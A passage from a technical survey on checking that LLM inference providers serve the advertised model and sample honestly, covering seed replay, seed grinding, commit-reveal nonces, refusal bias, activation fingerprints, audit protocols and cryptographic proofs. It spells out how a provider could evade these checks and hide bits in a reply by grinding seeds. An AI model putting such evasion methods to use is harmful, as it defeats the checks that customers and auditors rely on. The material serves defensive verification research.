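However, the estimate is not perfectly calibrated, and about 0.1% of correctly sampled Qwen tokens received the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second check, on the token's rank among the raw logits. An unlikely token counts as suspicious if it is among the model's top eight and dangerous if it is not. A suspicious token can carry at most three bits, because it is one of eight. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that the 2% figure is an average over ordinary prompts, so someone who chose prompts with many near-ties would find more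 branching points.

The calculation also assumes that the provider cannot influence the seed. If the provider can pick the seed, it can choose among many complete replies, each of which would pass the replay.

### Checks at temperature zero

Greedy decoding uses no random noise, so the verifier doesn't need the seed. Token-DiFR then reduces to the difference between the highest logit and the logit of the provider's token. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can run this check on a host of an open-weight model today, without the host's cooperation.

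They did so in November 2025 with five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens per host. For comparison, they measured their own copies with 16-bit weights, 8-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache and 4-bit weights. Groq scored between the 16-bit copy and the copy with an 8-bit KV cache, consistent with the nearly 16-bit service it advertised. Silicon Flow, which advertised 8 bits, scored close to the copy with 8-bit weights. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the 16-bit reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. High scores therefore showed that a service followed a different specification, but not that its quality was worse.

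This check is good at finding honest mistakes, but a provider that wants to cheat can run the advertised model when a request sets the temperature to zero and a cheaper one otherwise. Even if the provider always runs the advertised model, greedy replies can't be used to check how it draws its random values.

### Speculative decoding

Token-DiFR assumes that the sampler makes one ordinary draw per token. Speculative decoding, with its draft model, breaks this assumption.

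Suppose the cheaper substitute serves as the draft model for the sky prompt and proposes *pink*. The draft model gives *pink* a probability of 0.10, and the large model gives it 0.05. If u = 0.62, the engine rejects *pink* because 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.062, which is more than 0.05. It then draws from the part of the large model's distribution that exceeds the draft model's. Only *blue* is more probable under the large model (0.50) than under the draft model (0.40), so the engine returns *blue*. A verifier who replayed an ordinary inverse-CDF draw with the same u would expect *grey* and count a correctly sampled token as a mismatch.

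Karvonen and colleagues propose a separate rule for speculative decoding. The server records whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement after a rejection, or the extra token that the large model adds after accepting every proposal. The verifier then runs both models over the reply and computes the probability of each token given its recorded case and the seed. If that calculation is too complicated, the verifier can run the provider's sampling procedure perhaps 1,000 times with the same seed, adding random noise to the logits each time, and count how often it returns the provider's token. This simulation works for any sampler whose code the verifier has.

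They haven't tested the rule for speculative decoding, and different versions of the technique would each need their own.

### Which services accept a seed?

To replay a reply sampled at ordinary temperatures, a verifier needs the weights, the seed and the exact sampling code. Outsiders can't replay a closed model's replies because they don't have its weights, but the developer can replay its own traffic to look for faults or intrusions. If the developer has logged the seeds, it can check any past request this way.

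Most of the software needed to replay a reply already exists for open-weight models. vLLM accepts a seed with each request, and its sampling code is public. SGLang has a sampling function that computes Gumbel noise from a hash of the seed, as Gond and colleagues describe. But a host running either engine might not let customers set the seed or tell them which version it uses.

A seed parameter alone isn't enough for replay, because different samplers can turn the same seed into different tokens. Zhao and colleagues note that a request must also receive the same random number even if it moves to a different place in the batch as other requests finish. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that hosts of open-weight models all adopt one public sampler, such as vLLM's. They argue that hosts would lose little by doing so, since the sampling code is only a few dozen lines long and rarely limits speed.

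Among closed commercial services, OpenAI has offered a seed parameter, which is now deprecated. Rinberg and colleagues sent repeated requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's API and compared thousands of replies. The replies differed, but the differences first arose at a small number of token positions, much as numerical noise would cause. This suggests that the seed controlled the sampling at the time. However, the test only checks repeatability. A provider that ran a cheaper model with the requested seed would give equally repeatable replies, and only someone with the advertised model's weights could detect the substitution by replaying the replies.

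## Who should choose the randomness?

A provider that picks its own seeds can generate several replies in private, send the one it prefers and report the seed that produced it. Every token will still pass replay, because replay doesn't check how the seed was chosen.

### Seed grinding

Suppose the provider wants to answer the sky prompt with *pink*, which has a probability of 0.05. The chance that at least one of k seeds gives *pink* is 1 − 0.95^k, which is about 40% for 10 seeds and 95% for 60. The search takes almost no extra compute when the target is the first token. The logits are the same for every seed, so the provider runs one forward pass and repeats only the draw. For a target later in the reply, such as a brand name, it has to generate each candidate reply at least that far.

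Counting replies can expose grinding only if the provider grinds often. If it tries 60 seeds on one request in a hundred, the overall frequency of *pink* rises from 5% to 5.9%. A verifier would need about 3,800 draws of the same prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Grinding can also hide a message. Hiding ten bits in one reply would take about 1,024 candidate replies on average. Rinberg and colleagues therefore assume that a trusted generator supplies the random values, that each seed is tied to one request, and that retries are limited and auditable. They warn that replay's guarantees are much weaker without this assumption. Letting the customer pick the seed would not help in their setting, because the customer may be working with the intruder.

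The same attack works on any random choice that depends only on data the provider controls. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs that check randomly selected parts of a model's computation. If the selection depends only on the provider's record of the computation, the provider can keep altering the record until the selection misses the false part. With the paper's settings for a 70-billion-parameter model, hiding one false part would take 1.019 attempts on average, so the first attempt would nearly always succeed.

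### Committing to the seed in advance

A provider can publish a commitment to a seed, such as its hash, before the prompt arrives. After the reply, the provider reveals the seed, and the verifier checks it against the commitment and uses it to replay the sampling. To cover many requests, the provider can publish a numbered list of commitments and use them in order.

This stops the provider from fitting the seed to the prompt, but the provider still chose the seeds alone and knows them all. With inverse-CDF sampling, it could keep only seeds whose first random value lies between 0.50 and 0.80, and the sky prompt would then always return *grey*. Alternatively, if the provider can decide which request gets which seed, having 60 unused seeds again gives it a 95% chance of producing *pink*. A strict counter for each customer would prevent that, but the provider could still choose convenient seeds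 at the start.

Song's proposed one-time commitment also covers a sampling key. The provider could use this key for any number of requests by computing each seed from the key and the request. To keep the provider from planning ahead, each seed should also depend on something the provider doesn't know when it commits.

### Adding a client nonce

The client can supply that missing part as a nonce, a fresh random value used once. The exchange has four steps:

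1. The provider picks a long random secret and sends the client its hash.
2. The client sends the prompt and a nonce.
3. The provider hashes the secret and the nonce together to get the seed, then generates and returns the reply.
4. The provider reveals the secret. The client checks it against the hash from step 1, recomputes the seed and replays the reply, or has an auditor do so.

A simpler way of combining two values shows why the order matters. Suppose the provider commits to 0.35, the client answers with 0.27, and the sampler adds them to get 0.62, which selects *grey*. (If the sum exceeds 1, the sampler subtracts 1.) If either party picks its number uniformly and independently of the other's, the sum is uniform too. But if the client names 0.27 first, the provider can pick 0.70 and get 0.97, which selects *pink*.

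If the provider commits to a hash of its secret before the client chooses a nonce, neither party can steer the seed, as long as the secret is long enough. If the secret had only 20 bits, the client could test all of the roughly one million possibilities against the hash and then choose a nonce that produces a seed it likes. The provider also learns the seed before the client does, so it can see what the reply will be and decide not to send it.

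*VeriLLM* (2025) uses a similar idea for several machines that share a computation. Each machine posts a commitment to its intermediate results, and a hash of all the commitments becomes a public seed that determines which positions to audit. If the machines post one after another, the last one can try several versions of its commitment and post the one that gives the most favorable seed. The protocol can prevent this by having every machine first commit to a nonce and then reveal it in a second round, although the last machine to reveal can still withhold its nonce.

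Online casinos that advertise "provably fair" games already let both sides contribute to the randomness. Typically, the site shows the player the hash of its server seed, the player supplies a client seed, and a counter changes the input for each bet. Once the site reveals the old server seed, the player can recompute all the bets that used it with a few lines of code. Recomputing a language model's reply would also require the model's weights.

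### Verifiable random functions

With a verifiable random function (VRF), the provider doesn't have to reveal the secret. It publishes a public key once and keeps the matching secret key. For each request, it applies the secret key to the client's nonce and the prompt to produce a random-looking value and a short proof, which anyone with the public key can check immediately.

Only one value passes the check for each input, so the provider can't try another seed. Some ordinary digital signature schemes lack this property because they allow many valid signatures on the same message. The client can't predict the value without the secret key, so it can't pick a nonce that produces a particular reply. It could send many nonces and keep the reply it likes best, but the provider would see all of those requests.

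The provider can compute the value as soon as the request arrives, so it can still predict the reply. It also has to use a single key, because a provider that can choose among 60 registered keys for each request can choose among 60 draws.

*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar, 2026) applies a VRF to model sampling. It proposes a blockchain whose miners earn rewards by answering users' queries with a public model. Each miner registers its public keys. To get each random value the model uses, the miner applies the VRF to a base seed from the blockchain and a position number, which also produces a proof for that value. The miner therefore can't choose the random values freely, although it can still decide which of its finished answers to publish.

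### Public beacons

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a new random value at fixed times. If the client and provider settle the request before the next value is published, then hash the two together to get the seed, neither can predict or bias it. They still have to trust the beacon's operator not to choose its values or leak them early. Having several independent organisations run the beacon jointly reduces that risk.

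The rule must also specify which beacon value applies, for example the first one after the provider signs a receipt for the request. If the provider can wait for a value it likes, it has a 40% chance of getting *pink* within ten values, the same as with ten seeds. In tests for *Seal, Then Sample*, the verifier rejected a proof when the beacon value didn't match.

The main drawback of a beacon is delay. One that publishes once a minute would add half a minute on average before the first token, which is too slow for a chat service. Beacons are better suited to overnight batch jobs, or to choosing which of the day's replies an auditor will replay, since no user is waiting for the result.

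### The seed rule in Sable

Solberg's *Sable*, which proves a whole reply cryptographically, lets the client's nonce alone supply the randomness. Apart from a fixed label, the rule is

r = SHA-256(n, C, SHA-256(x), policy),

where n is the client's 256-bit nonce, C the commitment to the weights, x the prompt, and the policy the temperature, maximum length and stop tokens. For the token at position t, the sampler hashes r with t and uses 30 bits of the result as its random number.

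Each input has a purpose:

- **The nonce** makes the seed unpredictable to the provider until the request arrives, so the provider can't test seeds in advance. A new nonce also gives a repeated prompt a new draw.
- **The weight commitment** ties the seed to one model. A registry publishes the commitment when the model is released, before any client picks a nonce, so the provider can't adjust the weights to suit a seed.
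- **The prompt** gives different questions different random values even if a client carelessly reuses a nonce. Otherwise, a provider that had seen the nonce once would know the later draws in advance.
- **The policy** does the same for different settings. If the provider applies a different temperature from the one the client requested, the two sides compute different seeds and the check fails.

Only the nonce adds randomness. The other inputs are safe to include because the client knows them and the provider can't change them after seeing the nonce. If it could, for example by adding a harmless-looking date to its system prompt, each possible date would give it a new seed to try. Solberg requires the client to receive the full sequence, including any system prompt, and the proof fails if the start of the sequence is hidden. Preventing grinding also requires the provider to fix its system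 prompt before it sees the nonce.

The rule protects the client from the provider, but not the other way round. A client with its own copy of an open-weight model could privately try 60 nonces, find one that gives *pink*, and present the provider's correct reply as evidence of bias. This doesn't matter if only the client needs convincing. If an outside auditor must also trust the result, the seed should also include either a beacon value or a secret that the provider committed to beforehand.

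### Refusing until the seed suits

All of these schemes leave the provider one option, which is to compute the reply and withhold it if it dislikes the result. The failure might look like a timeout, a rate limit or a moderation block. If the client then retries with a fresh nonce, the provider gets another draw.

Suppose the provider refuses an unwanted result once and accepts whatever comes next. The table shows the effect on the sky prompt.

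| Provider's aim | Requests it refuses | Frequency when honest | Frequency after refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| More *grey* | 70% | 30% | 51% |
| More *pink* | 95% | 5% | 9.75% |
| Less *blue* | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Less *pink* | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

Promoting a rare answer takes so many refusals that any customer would notice, but suppressing a rare answer is much easier to hide. The provider can make *pink* twenty times rarer by refusing one request in twenty.

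Solberg suggests that clients count refusals per prompt. If 1% of requests fail when the provider is honest, and deliberate refusals raise that to about 6%, a client could send the prompt 70 times and raise an alarm at three or more failures. This would catch the provider about 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. But a client who sends a prompt only once can't estimate its failure rate, and a provider can hide refusals by making them on busy days, when more requests fail anyway.

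Better messages alone can't solve this. In 1986, Richard Cleve proved that two parties who distrust each other cannot flip a perfectly fair coin by exchanging messages if either may stop early and the other must still settle on a result. In any protocol with m rounds, one party can bias the other's result by at least on the order of 1/m. The parties go from knowing nothing about the result to knowing it completely, so at least one message must reveal a noticeable amount, and whoever learns it first can quit. In the simplest protocol, the provider sees the coin first, and the client flips a new one if the provider quits. A provider that quits whenever it dislikes the result gets its preferred side 75% of the time. Reducing the bias to 1% would take on the order of 100 rounds.

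Cleve's theorem applies when quitting carries no penalty and gives the provider a new coin flip, and a service can change both conditions. The easiest change is to have the client retry with the same nonce. Under Sable's rule, the seed stays the same, so a provider that refuses can only withhold that reply. If the model is open-weight, the client can take the prompt and nonce to another host running the same integer model and get the identical reply. This works because Sable's nonce comes from the client alone. If the seed also included the first provider's secret, another host couldn't reproduce it.

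Sable can fail even when the provider is not cheating. Its integer model has no defined output when an intermediate value leaves the allowed range, so the program has to stop. Retrying with the same nonce would fail again, so the client needs a new one. If the weights are open, the client can first run the integer model itself to confirm the cause.

Solberg also suggests releasing the nonce only after the provider has promised to answer. For example, the client could send the prompt with a hash of the nonce, wait for a signed promise to reply by a deadline, and then reveal the nonce. If no reply came, the client could show the promise to others. The provider might claim that the nonce never arrived, so the client would have to post it where both sides and an auditor can see it.

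Limiting what the provider can foresee also helps. Rinberg and colleagues propose that a separate trusted system hold the key that expands the seed and release the random values for each token only after the inference server has committed to the previous token. This prevents the server from previewing the whole reply before deciding whether to send it. The server could still stop partway, but a user watching the text appear would see it break off.

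### Letting the client draw

The provider could also leave the draw to the client. It would return the probabilities for the next token, the client would draw a token with its own random number and send it back, and the provider would compute the next probabilities. Seed grinding would be impossible because the provider would never choose a seed. But it could still report false probabilities, for instance by giving *pink* 0.95 instead of 0.05, so the client would still need a way to check them.

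Having the client do the sampling takes a lot of bandwidth and adds delay. Qwen2.5-32B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. At two bytes per logit, the full list takes about 304 kilobytes per generated token, or 152 megabytes for a 500-token reply whose text would fit in a few kilobytes. Each generated token also needs a network round trip, which adds five seconds to that reply at 10 milliseconds per trip. Sending only the 20 most likely tokens would save most of the bandwidth, but the client would then sample from a truncated distribution.

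Full logits also reveal part of a closed model's weights. Qwen2.5-32B computes its 152,064 logits by multiplying an inner list of 5,120 numbers by a fixed matrix. If a closed model worked the same way, a client who collected slightly more than 5,120 sufficiently varied lists of logits could work out the length of the inner list and, up to a change of coordinates, the matrix. Complete probabilities are also useful for training an imitation of the model.

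*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) gives the client a way to check the logits of an open-weight model without running it. Most of a forward pass is multiplying large weight matrices by vectors. The server does these multiplications, and the client recomputes the steps between them, which take less computation.

A client that checks a few random entries of a claimed product y = Mx would probably miss an error in a single entry. Maverick therefore applies an error-correcting code, which spreads any error over a large share of a longer vector. The client takes a secret random combination of a few entries of the encoded y and compares it with the correct value, which it computes from x and a table prepared in advance. If an error affects at least half of the encoded entries, the probability that 31 random positions all miss it is at most 1 in 2^31. Even when some positions hit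 it, the errors can cancel out in the random combination, so the client repeats the test.

In the mode that only verifies replies, the server picks each token. It runs the whole model and streams every product and token to the client, which checks that each token has the largest logit. All the tests used greedy decoding. Merbaum and colleagues say the server could instead sample from a seed shared in advance without adding overhead. The server needs that seed from the start to keep generating without waiting for the client, so it could still refuse to answer based on the reply it expects.

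For Qwen3-32B, a laptop without a separate graphics processor stored 1.65 gigabytes, received about 13.8 megabytes per token and generated 8 tokens per second. Checking a token took 8.5 milliseconds. For the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, the laptop stored 3.3 gigabytes and generated 7 to 15 tokens per second. These storage figures assume the client reuses its secret combinations. Preparing new combinations for Qwen3-32B requires a 256-gigabyte table on disk.

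Maverick's other mode also hides the prompt from the server. The client masks every vector before sending it and removes the mask from the result. Only the client sees the logits, so it has to pick the token itself. The server therefore cannot search for a seed that produces a particular reply, or refuse a reply because of its content. But each token of Qwen3-32B takes 257 rounds of messages, or about 2.6 seconds at 10 milliseconds per round. Merbaum and colleagues recommend this mode only for fast local links, and tested it between two processors in the same machine.

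## Do fingerprints and logs of the computation show how a token was drawn?

Replaying a reply with a known seed compares only tokens, and a version of the model that is cheaper to run usually picks the same token as the original. But its activations, the internal values used to compute the logits, differ slightly at every position, even where the tokens match. Several schemes therefore have the provider record some activations while generating the reply. A verifier with the weights then runs the model over the finished text and compares its activations with the recorded ones.

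### Fingerprints of the last layer

At each position, the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces a list of 4,096 numbers, which take up 8,192 bytes. Sending the whole list for every token would use a lot of bandwidth, so the provider compresses it into a fingerprint.

*TOPLOC* (2025) keeps only the 128 largest activations, at one token in every 32. Large activations are the easiest to reproduce on other hardware, because the worst rounding errors mostly affect small ones. The provider encodes the positions and values of the 128 activations as a polynomial. Suppose it recorded just two, a 7 at position 2 and a 1 at position 5. The line y = 11 − 2x passes through both points, so the provider would send 11 and −2. The verifier computes its own activations, finds the largest at positions 2 and 5, and puts those positions into the formula to recover 7 and 1. Encoding 128 activations takes 128 coefficients,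 and the fingerprint is 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.

A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The verifier rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ from its own, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree. The table shows how many exponents differed in *TOPLOC*'s tests.

| What the provider ran | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
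|---|---|
| Advertised model, other hardware or attention software | 28 or fewer |
| Advertised model, told to praise tacos | 67 or more |
| Advertised model, told to avoid homelessness and poverty | 74 or more |
| Advertised model, told to advertise a vitamin supplement | 95 or more |
| A different model | 125 or more |

The test caught every changed model and prompt without a false alarm. With Llama 2 13B, making the fingerprints took the provider 0.26 milliseconds per token, and validation took 81 milliseconds. Quantization is harder to detect because the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was small. The tests did not cover compressed KV caches. *TOPLOC* also warns that customers could search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors, which would make an honest provider fail.

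Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, is more sensitive. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which has only a few rows. Each multiplies its list of activations by P, and the provider sends the result as its fingerprint. If a is the provider's list and â the verifier's, the score is the distance

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖.

Suppose the verifier's list is (3, 1, −2, 4) and P has a single row, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), so the verifier's fingerprint is 5. An honest provider with slightly different rounding might have (3.01, 0.99, −2.02, 4), which gives 5.01, a distance of 0.01. A quantized model might have (3.2, 1.1, −1.7, 4.3), which gives 5.15, a distance of 0.15. But (3.2, 0.8, −1.7, 4.3) gives exactly 5 because the changes cancel, so one row isn't enough. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random projections, guarantees that with enough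 rows the distances between fingerprints approximate those between the full lists.

Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, while Token-DiFR, the replay score, needed about 300. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with false alarms limited to 1%, Activation-DiFR needed about four tokens to detect 4-bit weights and up to 20 to detect an 8-bit KV cache. A verifier can therefore check short replies one at a time instead of averaging over many.

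The next table shows how many bytes per token the provider must send for the verifier to detect an 8-bit KV cache at two levels of AUC, again with false alarms limited to 1%. The verifier always used an H200 processor. The averages can be below one byte because the provider can skip most positions.

| Model and provider's processor | Activation-DiFR, AUC 0.99 | TOPLOC, AUC 0.99 | Activation-DiFR, AUC 0.9999 | TOPLOC, AUC 0.9999 |
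|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 | 2 | 14.5 | 30 | 54 |

Karvonen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each setup in the table. They say that TOPLOC's original rule, which uses one threshold for all models, fails to detect quantization. The last row shows that mismatched hardware increases the overhead of both methods far more than switching between them does.

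### Consistent text is not always sampled text

Neither fingerprint shows how the token was drawn. Suppose a provider wants the answer to the sky prompt to be *pink*, which has a probability of 0.05. It skips the sampler, adds *pink* to the end of the prompt, runs the advertised model over the result and records the fingerprints. The verifier runs the same model over the same text and gets the same activations, apart from numerical noise, so the provider passes the check.

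Even a fingerprint containing every activation in the model would not show how the provider chose *pink*. The activations at "is" determine the four probabilities and are the same whichever token comes next. The activations at *pink* depend on the token but not on how the provider chose it. An honest sampler that happened to draw *pink* would therefore leave the same record as a dishonest one that produced it.

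A matching fingerprint shows that the advertised model produces these activations when it reads this text. It doesn't show that the model's sampler wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues call this proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". The provider could have tried seeds until it got a reply it liked, discarded an earlier reply, hidden a message in the tokens or edited a sentence, as long as it ran the model over the final version. It could also have used the wrong temperature or filters, because the sampler applies those after the last layer. Replay would catch the provider that forced *pink* if the verifier knew the seed.

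### How much a provider can still save

Karvonen and colleagues argue that fingerprints nevertheless cover the part of inference where a provider could save the most money. The forward pass accounts for nearly all the cost of inference, and the draw for almost none. A provider that generates a reply with quantized weights still has to run the full model over it to produce valid fingerprints, which they conclude uses as much computation and memory as the provider had hoped to save.

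That argument is convincing for memory, since the provider has to keep the full weights loaded, but it overstates the computation needed. The provider already has the finished text, so it can process the whole reply in one prefill pass, as a verifier does. Karvonen and colleagues themselves estimate that prefill has three to five times the throughput of normal generation, so the extra pass takes a fifth to a third of the compute needed to generate the reply honestly. If quantization halves the compute for generation, the extra pass uses up 40% to 67% of the saving. If a much smaller model writes the reply with a tenth of the compute, the provider's total is only 30% to 43% of what honest generation takes.

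*TOPLOC* acknowledges that it cannot detect this second strategy, which resembles speculative decoding except that the provider keeps every token the small model proposes. The verifier can look for tokens that are too improbable under the advertised model, since its own pass over the text also gives the logits. But the provider can tune the small model's temperature to pass this check, as with any test of average likelihood. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR when a verifier needs the highest confidence.

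The provider could avoid the extra pass by training a small model to imitate the large model's activations. *TOPLOC* argues that this is unlikely to work, because a small model that reliably reproduced the last layer's activations would perform about as well as the large one. This argument is weaker for a scheme that checks only a learned summary of the activations.

### A check based on a trained secret

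*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scheme for users who can't run the model themselves. A trusted platform trains a small neural network that compresses the advertised model's activations on the prompt into a vector of about 4 kilobytes, which the provider returns with the reply. A second network computes a target from the prompt and a secret that the user has but the provider doesn't, and a third estimates that target from the provider's vector. The platform trains the networks so that the two results are close only if the advertised model processed the prompt.

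The check takes less than 0.01 seconds. In tests with five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, it wrongly rejected 3.0% to 4.4% of honestly processed queries and accepted at most 2.4% of queries that a smaller model had processed. If the check used no secret, a provider could search directly for a vector that passes, which worked 99.9% of the time. Even when the check uses a secret, a provider can train an adapter that makes a small model's activations resemble the large one's. For Llama 2 13B, this attack succeeded less than 50% of the time until the provider had collected more than 400 prompts under one secret. Sun and colleagues therefore have the platform replace each secret after about 400 to 600 prompts and retrain the networks after 200,000 secrets.

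SVIP's larger weakness is that it examines only the prompt's activations. A provider can run the advertised model on the prompt, return a valid vector, and then generate the reply with a cheaper model.

If the verifier asks for evidence only after receiving the reply, the provider can serve customers from a cheaper model and use the right one to answer the verifier. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) addresses this by having the provider commit to a record of the model's internal features at each position of the reply before the verifier asks anything. In a comparison with 11 substitutes, this method caught all of them and SVIP caught none. It added at most 2.1% to the provider's work. But a provider could still produce a valid record by running the right model over the substitute's text before committing.

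### VeriLLM

In commit-and-audit protocols, the provider keeps a fuller log and commits to it, and the verifier later asks to see randomly chosen parts. The usual commitment is a Merkle tree, which hashes the logged values in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any logged value would change the root. To open one of 1,024 values, the provider reveals it along with the ten hashes needed to recompute the root.

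*VeriLLM* applies this to a network of untrusted machines, each of which runs some of the model's layers. For every token, each machine signs a Merkle root of its output, and a scheduler passes the output to the next machine. Other machines, called verifiers, then recompute the layers by prefill and vote on whether the output was correct. To stop verifiers from voting without recomputing the layers, the protocol makes them commit to their own results before a verifiable random function selects which values they must reveal. If 5% of a verifier's values were wrong, a random check of 135 values would miss all the wrong ones only once in 1,000 audits.

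The protocol checks the draw much less thoroughly. The verifiers of the last layers test whether the reply's final token is the most probable one, but the formal rules don't require this at any other position. The machine that runs the last layers could therefore insert *pink* in the middle of a reply and pass. And if an honest sampler drew *grey* as the final token, the test would reject it, because *blue* is more probable. *VeriLLM* mentions sampling with a repeatable seed, but gives no rule for committing to the seed, temperature or filters.

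*VeriLLM* considers an attack in which a small model writes the reply and the large model only processes it, and claims that verifiers would find mismatched tokens at several positions. Verifiers could find these mismatches in greedy replies, since prefill gives them the logits at every position. The paper reports catching more than 99.8% of forged replies in tests, so the software may check more tokens than the formal rules require.

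The paper's main security analysis assumes that most verifiers across the network are honest, but the paper later describes one honest verifier per task as enough. If 40% of verifiers were dishonest, a randomly chosen committee of three would have a dishonest majority 35% of the time. A machine that loses a vote can appeal to a larger committee, but by the paper's formula that committee would need about 230 members to be right 99% of the time. A lone honest verifier could instead submit a zero-knowledge proof of the error, but the paper describes such proofs as impractical for models of this size.

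*VeriLLM* reports that verification takes about 1% as much computation as inference. In its timings for a 7-billion-parameter model, however, the verifiers' prefill took 33 milliseconds, or 2.6% of the 1,278 milliseconds needed to generate the reply, and the blockchain steps took another 15 milliseconds. Blockchain fees came to about $0.003 per reply. That is more than the text itself would cost, since the 128 output tokens in that test would come to less than a tenth of a cent at a typical price of a few dollars per million tokens. With the chosen thresholds, verifiers wrongly reject 1.9% of honest runs.

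The verifiers of the first layers see the whole prompt and reply, but the public sees only the Merkle roots, signatures, votes and a few sampled activations.

### CommitLLM

*CommitLLM*, developed by the software company LambdaClass and the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, lets a verifier check how a token was drawn. With each reply, the provider sends a receipt that commits it to the prompt, the deployment settings, the random values used in sampling, the number of tokens and a trace of the computation. When challenged, the provider opens the trace at the positions and layers the verifier requests. The verifier checks the opened computation, then uses the committed settings and random values to work out which token the sampler should have picked. A provider that committed to the random value u = 0.62, which selects *grey*, but sent *pink* would fail an audit of that position.

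The verifier needs only an ordinary processor, because it doesn't repeat the large matrix multiplications. It uses Freivalds' method to check a claimed product y = Wx. Before any audit, it picks a secret random row r and computes v = rW. It then compares v·x with r·y. The two must be equal if y is correct. For example, let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let x be (4, 5), so that y is (13, 15). With r = (3, 7), v is (6, 24), and both sides equal 144. If the provider claims that y is (13, 16), r·y is 151 and the check fails. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the comparison takes about 16,000 multiplications, instead of the 67 million needed to recompute Wx.

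The row must stay secret, because a provider that knew the row could construct a wrong y that passes the check. Only people who trust an auditor therefore have reason to accept its verdict. But anyone can prepare their own secret row from the public weights and run another audit while the provider still has the log, so the protocol doesn't need an honest majority.

The method can check attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, only approximately, because attention runs in 16-bit floating point and the verifier has to allow for numerical noise. In tests on 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, over 99.8% of the attention outputs were within one 8-bit step of the verifier's values, and the largest differences were eight or nine steps. A provider might be able to hide small changes within this tolerance. Routine audits check only a sample of the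 stored attention data from earlier tokens, while a deep audit checks all of it.

Recording the trace slows generation by 12% to 14%. Building the commitment adds more overhead than that, and in the current prototype the provider has to do it before finishing the request. Verification takes little time by comparison. For Llama 70B, a routine audit of ten layers takes about 1.3 milliseconds per token and a full audit about 10, so fully checking a 500-token reply would take roughly five seconds. According to LambdaClass, the main overheads are the memory needed to keep the logs and the bandwidth needed to open them.

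This overhead gives auditors a reason to open only a few positions, which makes rare changes hard to find. If a provider forces one token in a 500-token reply, an auditor who opens ten random positions has a 2% chance of finding it. If the provider forces every tenth token, the chance of finding at least one is about 65%. An outside auditor also needs to see the opened activations and enough of the conversation to check them, whereas a client auditing its own replies already has the text.

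The receipt also doesn't prevent seed grinding, because the provider issues it only after seeing the reply. The seed still has to depend on a client nonce or another value that the provider can't choose.

All of these methods require someone outside the provider to have the weights, unless the provider is checking its own systems. For closed models, *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider log about 1 kilobyte per token, commit to the logits used to choose each token, and give cryptographic proofs for randomly selected replies instead of opening the log.

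## Can a cryptographic proof cover a whole reply, including the draw?

A cryptographic proof can cover every token of a reply, the random draw behind each one and the point at which the reply ends. Solberg's *Sable* covers all three. The provider computes the proof after generating the reply, and a verifier can check it without the weights or a graphics processor. Unlike a spot check of a CommitLLM trace, the proof covers every position. The main drawbacks are that proving takes roughly 40 to 90 times as long as running the model over the same text, and that the provider has to serve a modified model that uses only integer arithmetic.

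### What the provider proves

Sable's statement has five public parts: the weight commitment, the policy (temperature, maximum length and stop tokens), the prompt, the reply and the client's nonce. All but the reply go into the seed. The provider proves that the committed weights, given this prompt and seed, produce exactly this reply. Changing a single token of the reply makes the statement false. The proof system's soundness guarantees that a provider has only a tiny chance of getting a false statement accepted.

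The verifier needs a trusted source for the weight commitment and for a second hash, which fixes everything in the model apart from the weights, such as scaling factors and tables. The provider can't be that source, because choosing the tables would let it choose the function that the proof covers. For an open-weight model, anyone can recompute both values with the published conversion program, although rare rounding ties can come out differently on other hardware. The client also has to split the text into tokens itself, because the proved statement is about token numbers.

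As in replay, one forward pass over the finished text is enough, so the provider doesn't have to prove each generation step separately. A 3,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply require a pass over 3,499 positions, because the last token of the reply isn't used to predict another.

### Turning a forward pass into equations

The provider commits to the intermediate results of the forward pass and proves that they satisfy the equations that define the model. For 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, the commitment covers about 600 billion numbers.

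Additions and multiplications are already equations, but rounding takes more work. Suppose one step divides 1,003 by 16 and rounds to the nearest whole number. The result c must satisfy

0 ≤ 1,003 + 8 − 16c < 16.

With c = 63, the middle expression is 3, which is in range. With c = 62 it is 19, and with c = 64 it is −13, both out of range, so the provider has only one valid answer.

Numerical noise makes ordinary floating-point inference unsuitable for this scheme, so Sable uses an integer model. It stores the weights in 8 bits, adds up their products exactly, and defines every rounding step.

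For speed, the proof system does all its arithmetic modulo the prime p = 2,130,706,433, keeping only the remainder after division by p. This can give an equation false solutions. No whole number solves 2c = 7 in ordinary arithmetic, for example, but c = 52 solves it modulo 97, because 104 leaves a remainder of 7. A provider could use such solutions to change the computation. Sable prevents this by limiting the size of every number so that neither side of an equation can reach p. Solberg gives the example of a step that normalizes activations, where a wrong value would pass without a limit because 130,050 × 16,384 is only 32,767 more than p.

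### Checking a long sum with random challenges

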